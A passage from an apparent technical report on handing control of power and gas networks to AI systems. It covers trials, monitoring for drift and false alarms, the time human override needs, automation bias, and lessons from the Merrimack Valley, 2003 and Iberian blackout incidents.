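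The agent almost certainly only advised operators. The paper describes checking its settings with power-flow calculations, and says that a pilot project to apply AI voltage control directly in a small zone was still under way. The trial was therefore closest to shadow operation, although reports that an AI system was "deployed" in a control centre can easily suggest otherwise. The developers also updated the agent twice a week, so the results describe a series of slightly different agents.

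The agent had no valid settings for 0.59% of snapshots, or about 43 cases, and would have needed a fallback in each. The snapshots add up to 25 days of operation, so it would have needed one nearly twice a day. This would be tolerable if the generators kept their previous settings, but less so if these cases tended to occur when voltages were already out of range.

The 2025 paper on East China reports similar agents in a provincial control centre, using about 9,000 snapshots for voltage control. It describes the results as verified in a live environment, but its case studies also use the operators' software to calculate the effects. The line flow data date from January to July 2020, so the paper is not evidence of a new trial despite its publication date.

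The live trials of 2025 and 2026 are narrower. Swissgrid's Optimizer and the gas-pressure trial by SGN and Utonomy both show how a network responds to a system's own actions, which the Chinese experiments do not. But the gas trial lasted six months, and six months without a harmful event at a single regulator station would support an upper bound no lower than six such events a year. Testing many stations would lower the bound, provided they do not all depend on the same forecast or software.

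According to its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), Ofgem plans to run Britain's next public test programme as a 12-month pilot from late autumn 2026, in an environment separate from operational systems. Companies that responded to the consultation asked for synthetic data to test rare scenarios. The pilot could help with replay and simulation, but companies will have to organise shadow operation and live trials themselves. Ofgem also says that taking part does not amount to approval.

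### Google's cooling system as a precedent

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of AI moving from recommending settings to controlling physical equipment directly. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced neural networks that recommended settings for the cooling plant, and operators checked and applied them. In August 2018 they announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Operators had told them that applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort, much as Swissgrid's staff later did.

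Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the cheapest combination that meets the safety constraints. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. It also described these safeguards:

- The software estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- It checks each action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checks it again before carrying it out.
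- Continuous monitoring looks for breaches of the constraints, and a breach returns the plant to a neutral state.
- The plant changes over gradually to conventional rules when AI control ends.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and they set narrower limits for the software than the equipment requires.

The case shows that a company can move to direct control in stages and keep simple equipment in reserve. But Google's announcement gives no failure rate. A data centre is also easier to control than a network, since one company owns the building, the cooling plant and the computers. If the temperature rises, the company can often move computing work elsewhere, and a failure mostly harms Google and its customers. A network operator cannot move a town's demand to another network, and a fault can spread to areas that took no part in the trial.

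The most important difference for power networks is that an overloaded line has no safe neutral state to return to, whereas Google's cooling plant can go back to conventional rules that already cooled the building adequately. A power company therefore has to prove separately that its fallback works before it lets the AI system act. In 2021, Marot, Donnot and colleagues mentioned Google's cooling system as a model for software that recommends actions to network operators, although by then the system had been acting without data centre operators' approval for more than two years.

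## Monitoring the system after the handover

Even a good test programme leaves out some conditions, and the network keeps changing after the tests end. A company that watched only flows and pressures would find out about many faults too late. For example, the safety filter could stop working for weeks without any visible effect if the AI system proposed nothing dangerous in that time.

The company therefore has to watch the measurements, the AI system's inputs and outputs, the filter and the fallback mode (the simpler form of control that takes over if the AI system stops or fails) as well as the network. These are possible indicators for the two delegations described earlier:

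| What to watch | Ten-substation power zone | Gas distribution district |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Minutes per week with a line above its permanent rating | Lowest far-end pressure each day, compared with the 22-millibar minimum |
| Measurements | Gap between the power entering and leaving each substation | Difference between the two far-end sensors, compared with its usual value |
| AI inputs and outputs | Share of hours with inputs outside the tested range; reversed orders per hour | Share of hours with inputs outside the tested range; hours per day at the highest or lowest setting |
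| Safety filter | Share of proposals altered, and average size of the change | The same |
| Fallback mode | Days since it last took over in a test, and megawatts it could curtail now | Days since the stations last returned to 32 millibars in a test, and minutes taken |

The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If the incoming lines carry 120 megawatts and the meters on the outgoing lines add up to 113, at least one meter is wrong, even if each reading looks plausible. Reversed orders can reveal an oscillation in which, for example, a battery and a wind farm keep undoing each other's corrections.

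If the share of proposals that the filter alters rises from 0.5% to 4%, either the AI system is proposing worse actions or the network is running closer to its limits. This is an early warning, because the filter may still be blocking every dangerous action. A drop to zero also needs investigating, because the filter may have stopped working.

The fallback mode is harder to monitor because it is normally idle. The company has to trigger it periodically and measure how long it takes to assume control. Its readiness also depends on the state of the network. In the earlier example of a controller that slowly drained a gas pipe, the fallback equipment could have passed every test while the linepack it needed was running out.

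### Methods of detecting trouble

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to check each one against the range covered in testing, but this misses unusual combinations. In a gas district, a high flow is normal on a cold day. On a warm day it may mean that a main has broken. A better check measures how far a combination lies from past data. Let a be the flow and b the temperature, each in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The distance D, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance, follows from:

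> D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

People burn more gas when it is cold, so suppose ρ is −0.9. If the flow is 2 standard deviations above average and the temperature is 2 below, D is about 2.1. If the temperature is instead 2 above, D is about 8.9, even though each value is still 2 standard deviations from its average.

This happened at FirstEnergy, the Ohio power company where the 2003 North American blackout began. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the company's summer study assumed a peak demand of 13,206 megawatts with only one power plant out of service. On the day of the blackout, demand peaked at just 12,166 megawatts, so a range check on demand would have found nothing unusual, even though three more generating units were out.

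Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not help when an input is wrong but looks normal, such as a reading from a pressure sensor stuck at 27 millibars. It also misses anything that is not an input, such as a tree growing towards a power line.

An AI system can also estimate how uncertain its own predictions are. One common method is to train several models on different samples of the same data and compare their predictions. If five models predict that an action will leave between 43 and 45 megawatts on a line, the controller can take it, but it should not if the predictions range from 38 to 60. However, if the data contain no case with a certain busbar coupler open, all five models may predict the same wrong flow when it is open.

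Engineers can compare these estimates with what happens. A range that is supposed to contain the true flow 90% of the time should miss it about 100 times in 1,000. But a good average can hide bad performance in rare conditions. If the range contains the flow 91% of the time on ordinary days and 41% of the time on the 2% of days with storms, it still contains it 90% of the time overall.

Comparison with an independent model is a stronger check because it can test how the AI system's actions affect the network. The model may be a digital twin, a detailed simulation updated with live measurements. In the earlier wind farm example, curtailing farm A by 3.5 megawatts should reduce the flow on the line by 2.8 megawatts. If the flow falls by only 1.4, the wind farm may not have carried out the whole order, someone may have switched a line, or a meter may be wrong. The comparison shows that the controller's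 model no longer fits the network, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Ofgem suggests detecting drift with digital twins, a different kind of AI component, or conventional systems. Whichever the company chooses has to be independent of the AI system, since a twin that reads the same faulty meter won't reveal the error. Keeping a twin accurate also takes work. The task force spent thousands of hours matching a model of the eastern North American grid, with over 43,000 buses, to records from more than 1,500 locations. A ten-substation zone is far easier to model, but its twin will still be wrong whenever someone switches a line and the change does not reach the model.

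### The Merrimack Valley gas disaster

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. No AI was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board tested the pressure regulators afterwards and found that they worked as designed (*Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley*, 2019).

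Fourteen regulator stations lowered the gas pressure from about 5 bar to about 30 millibars for the local network. Each had two regulators in series, the second as a backup. The regulators responded to the pressure in the main, which reached them through small pipes called sensing lines. That afternoon a crew was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 16:00 the crew cut off the old main, as the work plan required. But the plan did not include moving the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile away, which still ran to the old main. As the pressure in the abandoned main fell, both regulators opened fully to raise it and let high-pressure gas into the network that supplied homes.

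The gas company's monitoring centre recorded the pressure rise at 15:57. The first high-pressure alarm came at 16:04, and the controller called a technician two minutes later. An alarm for rapid change came only at 16:07. The centre could monitor pressures but not operate the stations, so technicians went out to check all 14 to find the one at fault. At 16:30 one of them heard gas rushing through the Winthrop Avenue regulators and shut them down.

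A monitor that checked only the condition of the regulators would have found no fault. The backup regulator did not help, because it took its pressure reading from the same abandoned main. An AI controller with the same false reading would very probably have raised the pressure too. A better monitor would have compared how far each valve was open with a pressure reading from elsewhere in the network. A valve that keeps opening while the downstream pressure climbs above its target indicates a fault, whatever controls the valve. This check could have raised an alarm before the pressure reached a fixed alarm level, and it would have identified the station at fault.

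The fallback mode in the gas district delegation could have failed in the same way. It returns the stations to a fixed setting of 32 millibars. The Winthrop Avenue regulators already had a fixed setting of about 30 millibars, but a regulator can hold its setting only if it senses the pressure in the right pipe.

The company required crews to consult the department that maintained the regulators if they dug within 25 feet of a regulator station, but this crew was over 2,000 feet away. A rule based on which pipes were connected to the station would have worked better than one based on distance. Any work on a pipe that a sensor depends on should invalidate the sensor's readings until someone has checked them. The danger was already known from a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

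### The 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which also did not involve AI, cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, says that FirstEnergy's alarm system failed shortly after 14:14 and did not work again until after the blackout. The operators did not know it had failed, and a screen without alarms looks the same whether the network is quiet or the alarm system is broken.

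The task force later simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that until 15:05 none would have pushed a line or voltage past its limit. Because the network was still sound, for about 50 minutes FirstEnergy could have discovered the fault only by watching its monitoring system. At 15:05 the first of three important lines touched a tree and tripped. By about 15:46 the only way to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06.

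A backup computer made little difference. IT World Canada reports that the alarm server failed at 14:41 and automatically switched to its backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A check for a running server at 14:45 would have found the backup running, although the alarms still didn't work. Staff noticed a problem only when the lights in their building flickered at 15:42.

FirstEnergy had no procedure for telling operators whether their monitoring tools worked, or for testing those tools effectively after repairs. One remedy is a separate device that tests the whole alarm chain every minute. It sends in an artificial reading that breaks a limit on an imaginary line, then checks that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. If the alarm does not appear within two minutes, the device sounds its own buzzer. With such a device, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the failure more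 than 45 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. A safety filter needs a similar test that regularly sends it a proposal it has to block.

On the same afternoon, a state estimator failed at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability in the region. A state estimator fits a model of the network to live measurements. At about 12:15 the model stopped matching the measurements because it included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs while he corrected this, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. When staff noticed at about 14:40, the model still did not match because another line had tripped at 14:02. An operator wrongly said that this line was in service, and MISO did not confirm its true status until about 15:29.

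MISO's staff spent most of an hour trying to repair the tool, although the mismatch was a sign that a line had tripped. A company that uses a digital twin should therefore have its operators check the actual switch positions as soon as the twin and the measurements disagree.

### Why most alarms are false

Operators will not keep investigating every disagreement if most turn out to be harmless. Suppose a monitor decides once an hour whether conditions are abnormal. One hour in 10,000 truly is abnormal. The monitor catches 99% of these hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. A million hours would include 100 abnormal ones, of which the monitor catches 99. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 normal hours. The share of alarms that are real is:

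> 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

One site would have about 88 alarms a year, of which fewer than one on average would be real. A control centre responsible for 50 sites would get about 12 alarms a day, and its operators would soon learn to dismiss them. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor checks. If it checks every five minutes and has a 1% false-alarm rate per check, one site would get about 1,050 false alarms a year.

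Catching all 100 abnormal hours would hardly help, because still only 1% of the monitor's alarms would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of them real. Two monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 1% miss rate, could achieve this if an alarm required both to agree and their errors were independent. Together they would still catch about 98% of the abnormal hours. Monitors that read the same sensors make many of the same errors, so combining them would help less. Waiting to see whether an alarm persists also removes some false alarms, though a power company with an overloaded line may not have time to wait.

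The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure during shadow operation. The 99% detection rate is much harder to measure, since a site has less than one abnormal hour a year, so the company has to feed the monitor artificial faults instead. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 300 artificial faults would support a miss rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of fault that the engineers thought of.

The monitor could respond to weak warnings by tightening the filter's limits for an hour, which does little harm if the warning is false, and alert the operator only when several indicators agree.

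### Drift

Drift is a change in the network, the data or the model that makes earlier test results less applicable. For example, a new biomethane plant may reverse the summer flow in a gas main. Ofgem's list of causes includes ageing, a changing environment, changes in how a signal is sampled or timed, and changes in how far staff trust the AI component. In the earlier stability example, one step of delay halved the range of safe gains, so a slower communications link could make a controller unstable even if its software stayed the same.

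Drift is often so gradual that no single day looks abnormal. Suppose a model's daily error in predicting the pressure at the far end of a gas district averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 millibar. Then the network changes and the average error becomes 0.5 millibars. An alarm for any error above 3 millibars would take about 160 days, on average, to go off. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, detects the change sooner by adding up small errors:

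> S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + error − 0.25)

An alarm set to go off when S exceeds 8 takes about 29 days on average to do so. Both methods would raise a false alarm about once every two years if the daily errors are independent and normally distributed.

Some drift produces no prediction errors. If a battery loses capacity, the controller may curtail wind farms more often and still keep every flow within its limit. Ofgem warns that, without additional checks, faulty operation of a "black box" system can be indistinguishable from normal operation. In the battery example, the cost of curtailment would reveal the problem, so the company should track the cost of control as well as whether it works.

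### Updating an approved system

Operators can respond to drift by retraining the AI system on recent data, but this creates a different controller, and the old one's clean record doesn't carry over to it. The 30,000 clean trials in the earlier example would take 104 days, but Grid Mind's developers updated their voltage-control agent twice a week. At that rate, each version could make only about 1,000 decisions before being replaced, and even a perfect record over that many would not show that the failure rate was below 0.3%.

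How much evidence the company loses depends on what has changed:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the AI system | Trials of its decisions; stability proofs, unless the new version still meets their conditions | Tests of the filter and fallback mode |
| New line or main, or a new layout | Stability proofs, filter tests and sensor checks that assumed the old network | Tests of which commands the equipment accepts |
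| New sensors or slower communications | Stability proofs and measured false-alarm rates | Tests of mechanical protection that does not use them |
| New version of the safety filter | Evidence that the filter keeps actions within limits | Tests of the AI system's unfiltered proposals |
| Another automatic controller nearby | Evidence that the controllers are stable together | Tests of the original controller's software |

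A company that relies on a simple filter and mechanical protection has less to repeat after retraining the AI system than one that relies mainly on the system's record.

One-time approval is enough only if the system doesn't change afterwards. The UK government writes that continuous software updates challenge this "test-then-deploy" model, and that many regulatory tools are designed for discrete, visible changes. Its example is a routine model update that subtly shifts how storage is dispatched across a region. Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose an update passes if it changes a battery's typical output by no more than 3% from the previous version. Ten updates that each raise output by 2% would all pass, but together they would raise it by 22%. The company should therefore compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally approved.

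Freezing the software keeps the existing evidence about it valid, but drift builds up. Continuous learning would keep the model current without leaving enough time to test it, so scheduled updates look like the best compromise for a live network. The company could keep the software fixed for a year, run the new version in shadow operation beside the old one, and then release it in a single zone. Approval could cover the version in use, this update procedure and the size of the permitted changes.

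Even a yearly release schedule leaves gaps. A gas company that releases a new version in May has to rely on simulations of past winters until cold weather comes. An urgent security fix cannot wait for the next scheduled release. The company can keep the previous version ready in case an update goes wrong, but it must keep testing that version against the current network, or it may reinstate software that no longer suits the network.

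## Human override and the time it needs

An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the AI system is doing. It is a safeguard against problems that testing and monitoring have missed, but it works only if the operator notices the problem, understands it well enough to choose a response, has time to respond, and has a safe action available.

Human override failed for different reasons in the accidents described earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had time to act but noticed nothing, MISO's staff noticed a mismatch but misunderstood it, and the gas controller in the Merrimack Valley saw the pressure rise but could not operate the regulators.

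Having plenty of time does not make up for failing to meet the other conditions. When an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, control room operators misread the alarms, restarted the pumps twice and did not recognise the leak for over 17 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. If each of the four conditions is met in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, override works in only about 66% of emergencies.

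### Stopping the AI system and making the network safe

A stop button ends the AI system's control but does not by itself make the network safe. The line in the earlier example has a limit of 50 megawatts and would carry 56 without the controller. The controller takes 3.2 megawatts off the line by charging a battery and 2.8 by curtailing a wind farm. Suppose an operator suspects a software fault and presses stop. If that cancels the controller's orders, the overload returns immediately. If it freezes them, the flow stays at 50 only until the wind picks up or the battery is full. A battery that charges at 4 megawatts and has room for 4 megawatt-hours fills in an hour, and then the 3.2 megawatts return to the line.

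Sometimes the operator has to change the network before stopping the controller. The two parallel lines described earlier can safely carry 120 megawatts instead of 100 only while the controller is running. Switching it off at the higher flow breaks no limit if there is no fault, but it leaves the lines exposed to the next one. The safe order is to reduce the flow to 100 megawatts and then stop the controller.

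In a gas district, freezing the last setting can cut off customers hours later. Suppose the operator in the earlier gas example stops the controller at midday, when the station supplies 24.5 millibars. At the evening peak, the pressure falls by 10 millibars between the station and the far end of the district, which leaves 14.5 millibars where customers need 22. Returning the station to 32 millibars avoids this.

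The right fallback mode differs between networks, and sometimes between hours of the day. If the fallback has not been tested, pressing the stop button may turn a suspected fault into a real emergency, and an operator who knows this will hesitate to press it. The test should take place while the controller is actively running the network, because taking over from an idle controller proves very little.

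### Two time budgets

The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when an action can still prevent harm. That moment, described earlier as the last time to decide, is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs.

For power, suppose a network the size of Britain's holds 120 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy and loses 1 gigawatt of generation. The formula given earlier puts the initial fall in frequency at:

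> 50 × 1 / (2 × 120) ≈ 0.21 hertz per second

If nothing responds, the frequency falls in about 6 seconds from 50 to 48.8 hertz, where Britain's automatic load shedding begins. A battery that takes one second to reach full power leaves about 5 seconds to act. In practice, governors and batteries slow the fall, but they do so without an operator's command.

For gas, suppose a transmission network has 20 million cubic metres of usable linepack, and supply falls short of demand by 4 million an hour. The linepack lasts 5 hours. If extra gas from a coastal terminal needs 3 hours to take full effect, operators have to order it within 2 hours.

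Gas operators can also gain time by cutting demand, even if the cut covers only part of the shortfall. After 2 hours, 12 million cubic metres of linepack are left, enough for 3 more hours. If large customers then cut their use by 2 million cubic metres an hour, the remaining gas lasts 6 hours instead. These figures assume that the linepack is in the right place, since a town on a narrow branch may lose pressure long before the total runs out.

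An operator can override the AI live only if they can notice, understand and act within the time budget. Suppose an operator at the desk needs 30 seconds to notice an alarm, 90 seconds to understand it and 30 seconds to give an order, a total of two and a half minutes. The table applies this to some of the report's earlier examples, using illustrative figures.

| Function | Time until harm | Time for the remedy to work | Time budget | What a person can do |
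|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency support after losing 1 gigawatt | 6 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds | Set limits in advance |
| Relieving a line that will trip in 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 40 seconds | 50 seconds | Set limits in advance |
| Relieving a line that will trip in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | Override, with 30 seconds to spare |
| Stopping a regulator that has stuck open on a local gas main | 1 minute | A few seconds | Under 1 minute | Rely on relief and slam-shut valves |
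| Covering a shortfall in gas transmission | 5 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | Override |

Two and a half minutes is an optimistic estimate of the time a human override needs. Nuclear designers in several countries use a rule of thumb that safety should not depend on operator action in the first 30 minutes after a fault. By that standard, only the last row of the table allows enough time for live override.

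Where override is impossible, people still set how much power the controller may inject, how fast it may act and when the delegation ends. They can also withdraw the delegation after an event, but they cannot intervene during one, so a company should not list human override among the safeguards for that function.

Automatic protection can also be too slow. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, describes how an overloaded line disconnected and part of the network became isolated. The gap between generation and demand there was so large that automatic load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the area collapsed immediately. An isolated area has few rotating machines. If they stored only 10 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy and generation was 1 gigawatt short of demand, the frequency would fall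 by 1.2 hertz in half a second.

Gas operators do not always have hours to act either. After a transmission pipe ruptured in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people, the company took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Noticing the rupture sooner would have helped only up to a point, because nobody could shut the pipe from the control room and workers had to travel to the valves to close them by hand.

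### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to excessive voltage and calls it the first of its kind in Europe. The panel did not list AI among the causes. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected network operators chaired the panel, which is some protection against a self-serving finding.

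High voltage disconnected power plants in a chain reaction. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants absorb some of it, as do shunt reactors, coils that operators connect to lower the voltage. When high voltage made a plant disconnect, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected.

Many wind and solar plants made this worse because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. With a ratio of 0.2, a plant that cut its output from 100 to 50 megawatts would also cut its absorption from 20 to 10 megavars (the unit of reactive power). NESO explains that Spain required thermal plants, but not yet renewable ones, to regulate voltage dynamically.

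The timeline below follows the expert panel's account, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Time | What happened | What could still have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltages began to vary more widely | People, by calling in a power station to control voltage |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation | People, who reduced exports and reconnected lines |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to climb quickly | Automatic reactor switching; voltage control at wind and solar plants |
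| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, and 355 megawatts were lost | The same, with about 20 seconds left |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | Plant protection, if its settings had allowed plants to stay connected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding, which acted but could not stop the collapse |
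| 12:33:21 to 12:33:24 | The last links to France disconnected | Nothing |

Operators stopped the oscillations by overriding the normal running of the network. This was a correct response to the oscillations, but it brought a different problem closer because, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, lower exports and extra lines also pushed the voltage up.

Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), from the Spanish government's inquiry, records minute by minute what the operators did. As voltages dipped during the oscillations, they disconnected eight shunt reactors. When voltages rose again, they connected five between 12:26 and 12:28. They also looked for a power station in the south that could control voltage. The quickest needed an hour and a half to start, and they scheduled it for 14:00.

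Someone would have had to call on that station by 11:00 to have it running by 12:30. The first significant voltage variations appeared at about 10:30, so people had perhaps half an hour to recognise the danger, while voltages were still within their limits. Nobody has shown that this one station would have prevented the blackout, though the panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have.

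At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest by hand in time. The voltage at the Olmedilla substation rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds, so it passed 420 at about 12:32:27. An automatic rule that connected a reactor ten seconds later would have done so at about 12:32:37, 20 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped. An operator who needed two and a half minutes after the voltage passed 420 would have connected it at about 12:34:57, almost a minute and a half after the peninsula lost power.

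The operators also had poor warning. pv magazine reports that they lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the network needed and what generators supplied. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, so an alarm at the legal limit would have left almost no margin. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to the final report's section on incident classification, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so an override rule that waited for a formal violation would never have triggered.

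The parties disagree about which equipment should have acted. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that such static devices cannot replace the dynamic control that certain generators were required to provide. EPRI, an American research institute, points out that Spain had not widely automated the switching of static devices, which slowed its response. Both may be right, and the expert panel recommends both automating the reactors and having generators control voltage dynamically, so that neither depends on an operator acting in time.

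Neither remedy needs AI. A fixed rule could switch the reactors, but it would need careful design. Half an hour before the collapse, the voltage at some substations had swung by over 30 kilovolts roughly every 1.6 seconds, and a rule without a delay might have kept connecting and disconnecting reactors.

Load shedding failed because its designers had prepared for a different emergency, a fall in frequency. Cutting demand also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Any fallback mode for an AI system could have the same weakness, since engineers can test it only against emergencies they have thought of.

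### The ironies of automation

Even with enough time, an operator who rarely intervenes may be unprepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the automation does it properly. They also leave the operator the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator takes over when something unusual has happened, and so needs more skill than before automation but has had less practice.

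Suppose ten operators in a control room deal with 500 overloads a year, or 50 each. If an AI system handles 99% of them, five are left, so each operator deals with one about every two years. Those five are probably the most difficult.

Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Process operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who has been half-watching a controller for three hours takes over without that preparation, so the 90 seconds allowed for understanding in the earlier example could easily be too few.

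There is little evidence from working control rooms on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), a study of licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues had found that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails, especially once it chooses actions as well as analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this pattern in the nuclear operators and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not tested for it properly, and the dispute remains open.

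In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants checked the aid's diagnoses less than they should have. When it finally gave a wrong diagnosis, some followed it, mainly those who had checked least.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known figures on automation bias, which come from a simulated flight task. Students with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Students are a poor substitute for grid operators, but professional pilots made similar mistakes in a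 related experiment.

Operators are more likely to miss an automated controller's failures when it is consistently reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught 82% of automation failures when the automation's reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Years of dependable operation can therefore lead operators to stop monitoring the controller closely.

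Without practice, some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. If control rooms are similar, operators will lose the habit of working out which breaker to open long before they forget how to open it.

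### Takeover as a hazard

Each transfer of control is itself a risk if operators may be unready. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) make this risk the central test for nuclear power. They argue that highly automated control is acceptable only if people and the AI system can pass control to each other with acceptable risk. They work for the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald and presented the paper at ESREL, a European conference on safety and reliability.

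"Acceptable" here follows British safety practice. The operator of a plant must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and the remaining risk must also be tolerable. For takeover, the operator analyses how a transfer could go wrong in that plant, applies established good practice to each cause, and then adds safety margins and independent defences against causes nobody has identified. Where necessary, the operator also calculates the probability of failure and compares it with numerical targets.

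The paper's hazard analysis covers several ways a human override can fail. The operator may react too late, take over without knowing the state of the plant, or begin a takeover and not finish it. The operator may also take control during a phase that only the machine can handle safely, in which case the override causes the accident. Mascherona and colleagues cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which an incomplete transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual let reactor power rise too high within about 40 seconds.

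The paper's checklist is useful, but it isn't evidence that human takeovers can meet the standard. The paper reports no experiment or failure probabilities, and it assumes that AI is suitable for the task. It supports its claim that takeover is highly risky by citing a paper on the danger of language models seizing power, which is a different kind of takeover. It also rules out full autonomy and assumes that a person is always involved. That suits gas transmission, but no takeover procedure can make the risk acceptable for a function with a 5-second time budget, and the company has to design that function so that its safety never depends on a takeover.

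The ten-substation delegation described earlier returns the zone to the operator when a second line goes out of service. The rule is sensible, but on a stormy night it could return several zones at once, when the operator is busiest and an overload may already be developing. Frequent takeovers also give operators more chances to make mistakes. If a controller returns control once a week and operators mishandle 1% of takeovers, the company can expect a mishandled takeover about every two years.

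### What training and better displays can preserve

The usual reply is that operators can stay capable if companies invest in training, simulators and displays. Bainbridge herself thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the most spending on training. Some evidence supports this approach. In the process-plant experiment, Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience the aid failing during training, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly. The 82% detection rate in the 1993 study also suggests people stay alert when they see the automation fail occasionally.

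For decision support, a company could occasionally insert a bad recommendation and block it if the operator accepts it. That would keep operators alert and measure how often they catch mistakes. For autonomous control, operators have to practice catching mistakes in a simulator, because nobody should insert bad actions into the control of a live network.

Judging by the pilots' results, operators probably need more practice in diagnosing a network whose AI system has stopped or is wrong than in giving orders. They should practise with the fallback mode running, since they will have to work with it. Power Magazine reports that the panel on the Iberian blackout recommended regular joint drills, and joint restoration training at least every three years. Training every three years would give operators about ten sessions in a 30-year career, which seems too few to maintain a skill they no longer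 use on the job.

Displays can shorten the time needed to understand a problem. Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) tested licensed reactor operators with displays that showed physical relationships in the plant, such as balances of mass and energy. The displays improved the operators' understanding of the situation, most clearly in events the designers had not anticipated. A gas display could similarly show the relationship between the valve and pressure readings that would have exposed the Merrimack Valley fault. In Spain, a live figure for missing reactive power might have made the danger visible at 10:30, when people could still act.

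Better training and displays might cut the time for understanding from 90 seconds to 30. The operator in the earlier example would then need 90 seconds in total, which leaves a comfortable margin if a line will trip in five minutes but is too long if it will trip in 90 seconds. The time saved would not help with a fall in frequency that lasts 6 seconds. The reply therefore holds for most of gas transmission and some congestion management, but not for the fastest functions, however well the company trains its staff.

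A company that relies on override should test it with unannounced drills during ordinary shifts, timing how long operators take from the first alarm to a safe network. By the 3/n rule, about 60 drills without a failure would support a failure rate below 5%, but only for the kinds of emergency in the drills. Ten operators could complete 60 drills in a year by doing six each. Gas drills take longer, because an operator who orders extra supply may not find out for three hours whether it was enough.

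## Who is accountable under present rules

Accountability covers four questions that the law often treats separately: who authorised the handover, who must be able to intervene, who has to explain an event, and who pays for it. Drills can show whether operators are able to intervene, but not who is accountable for an outage when nobody intervened.

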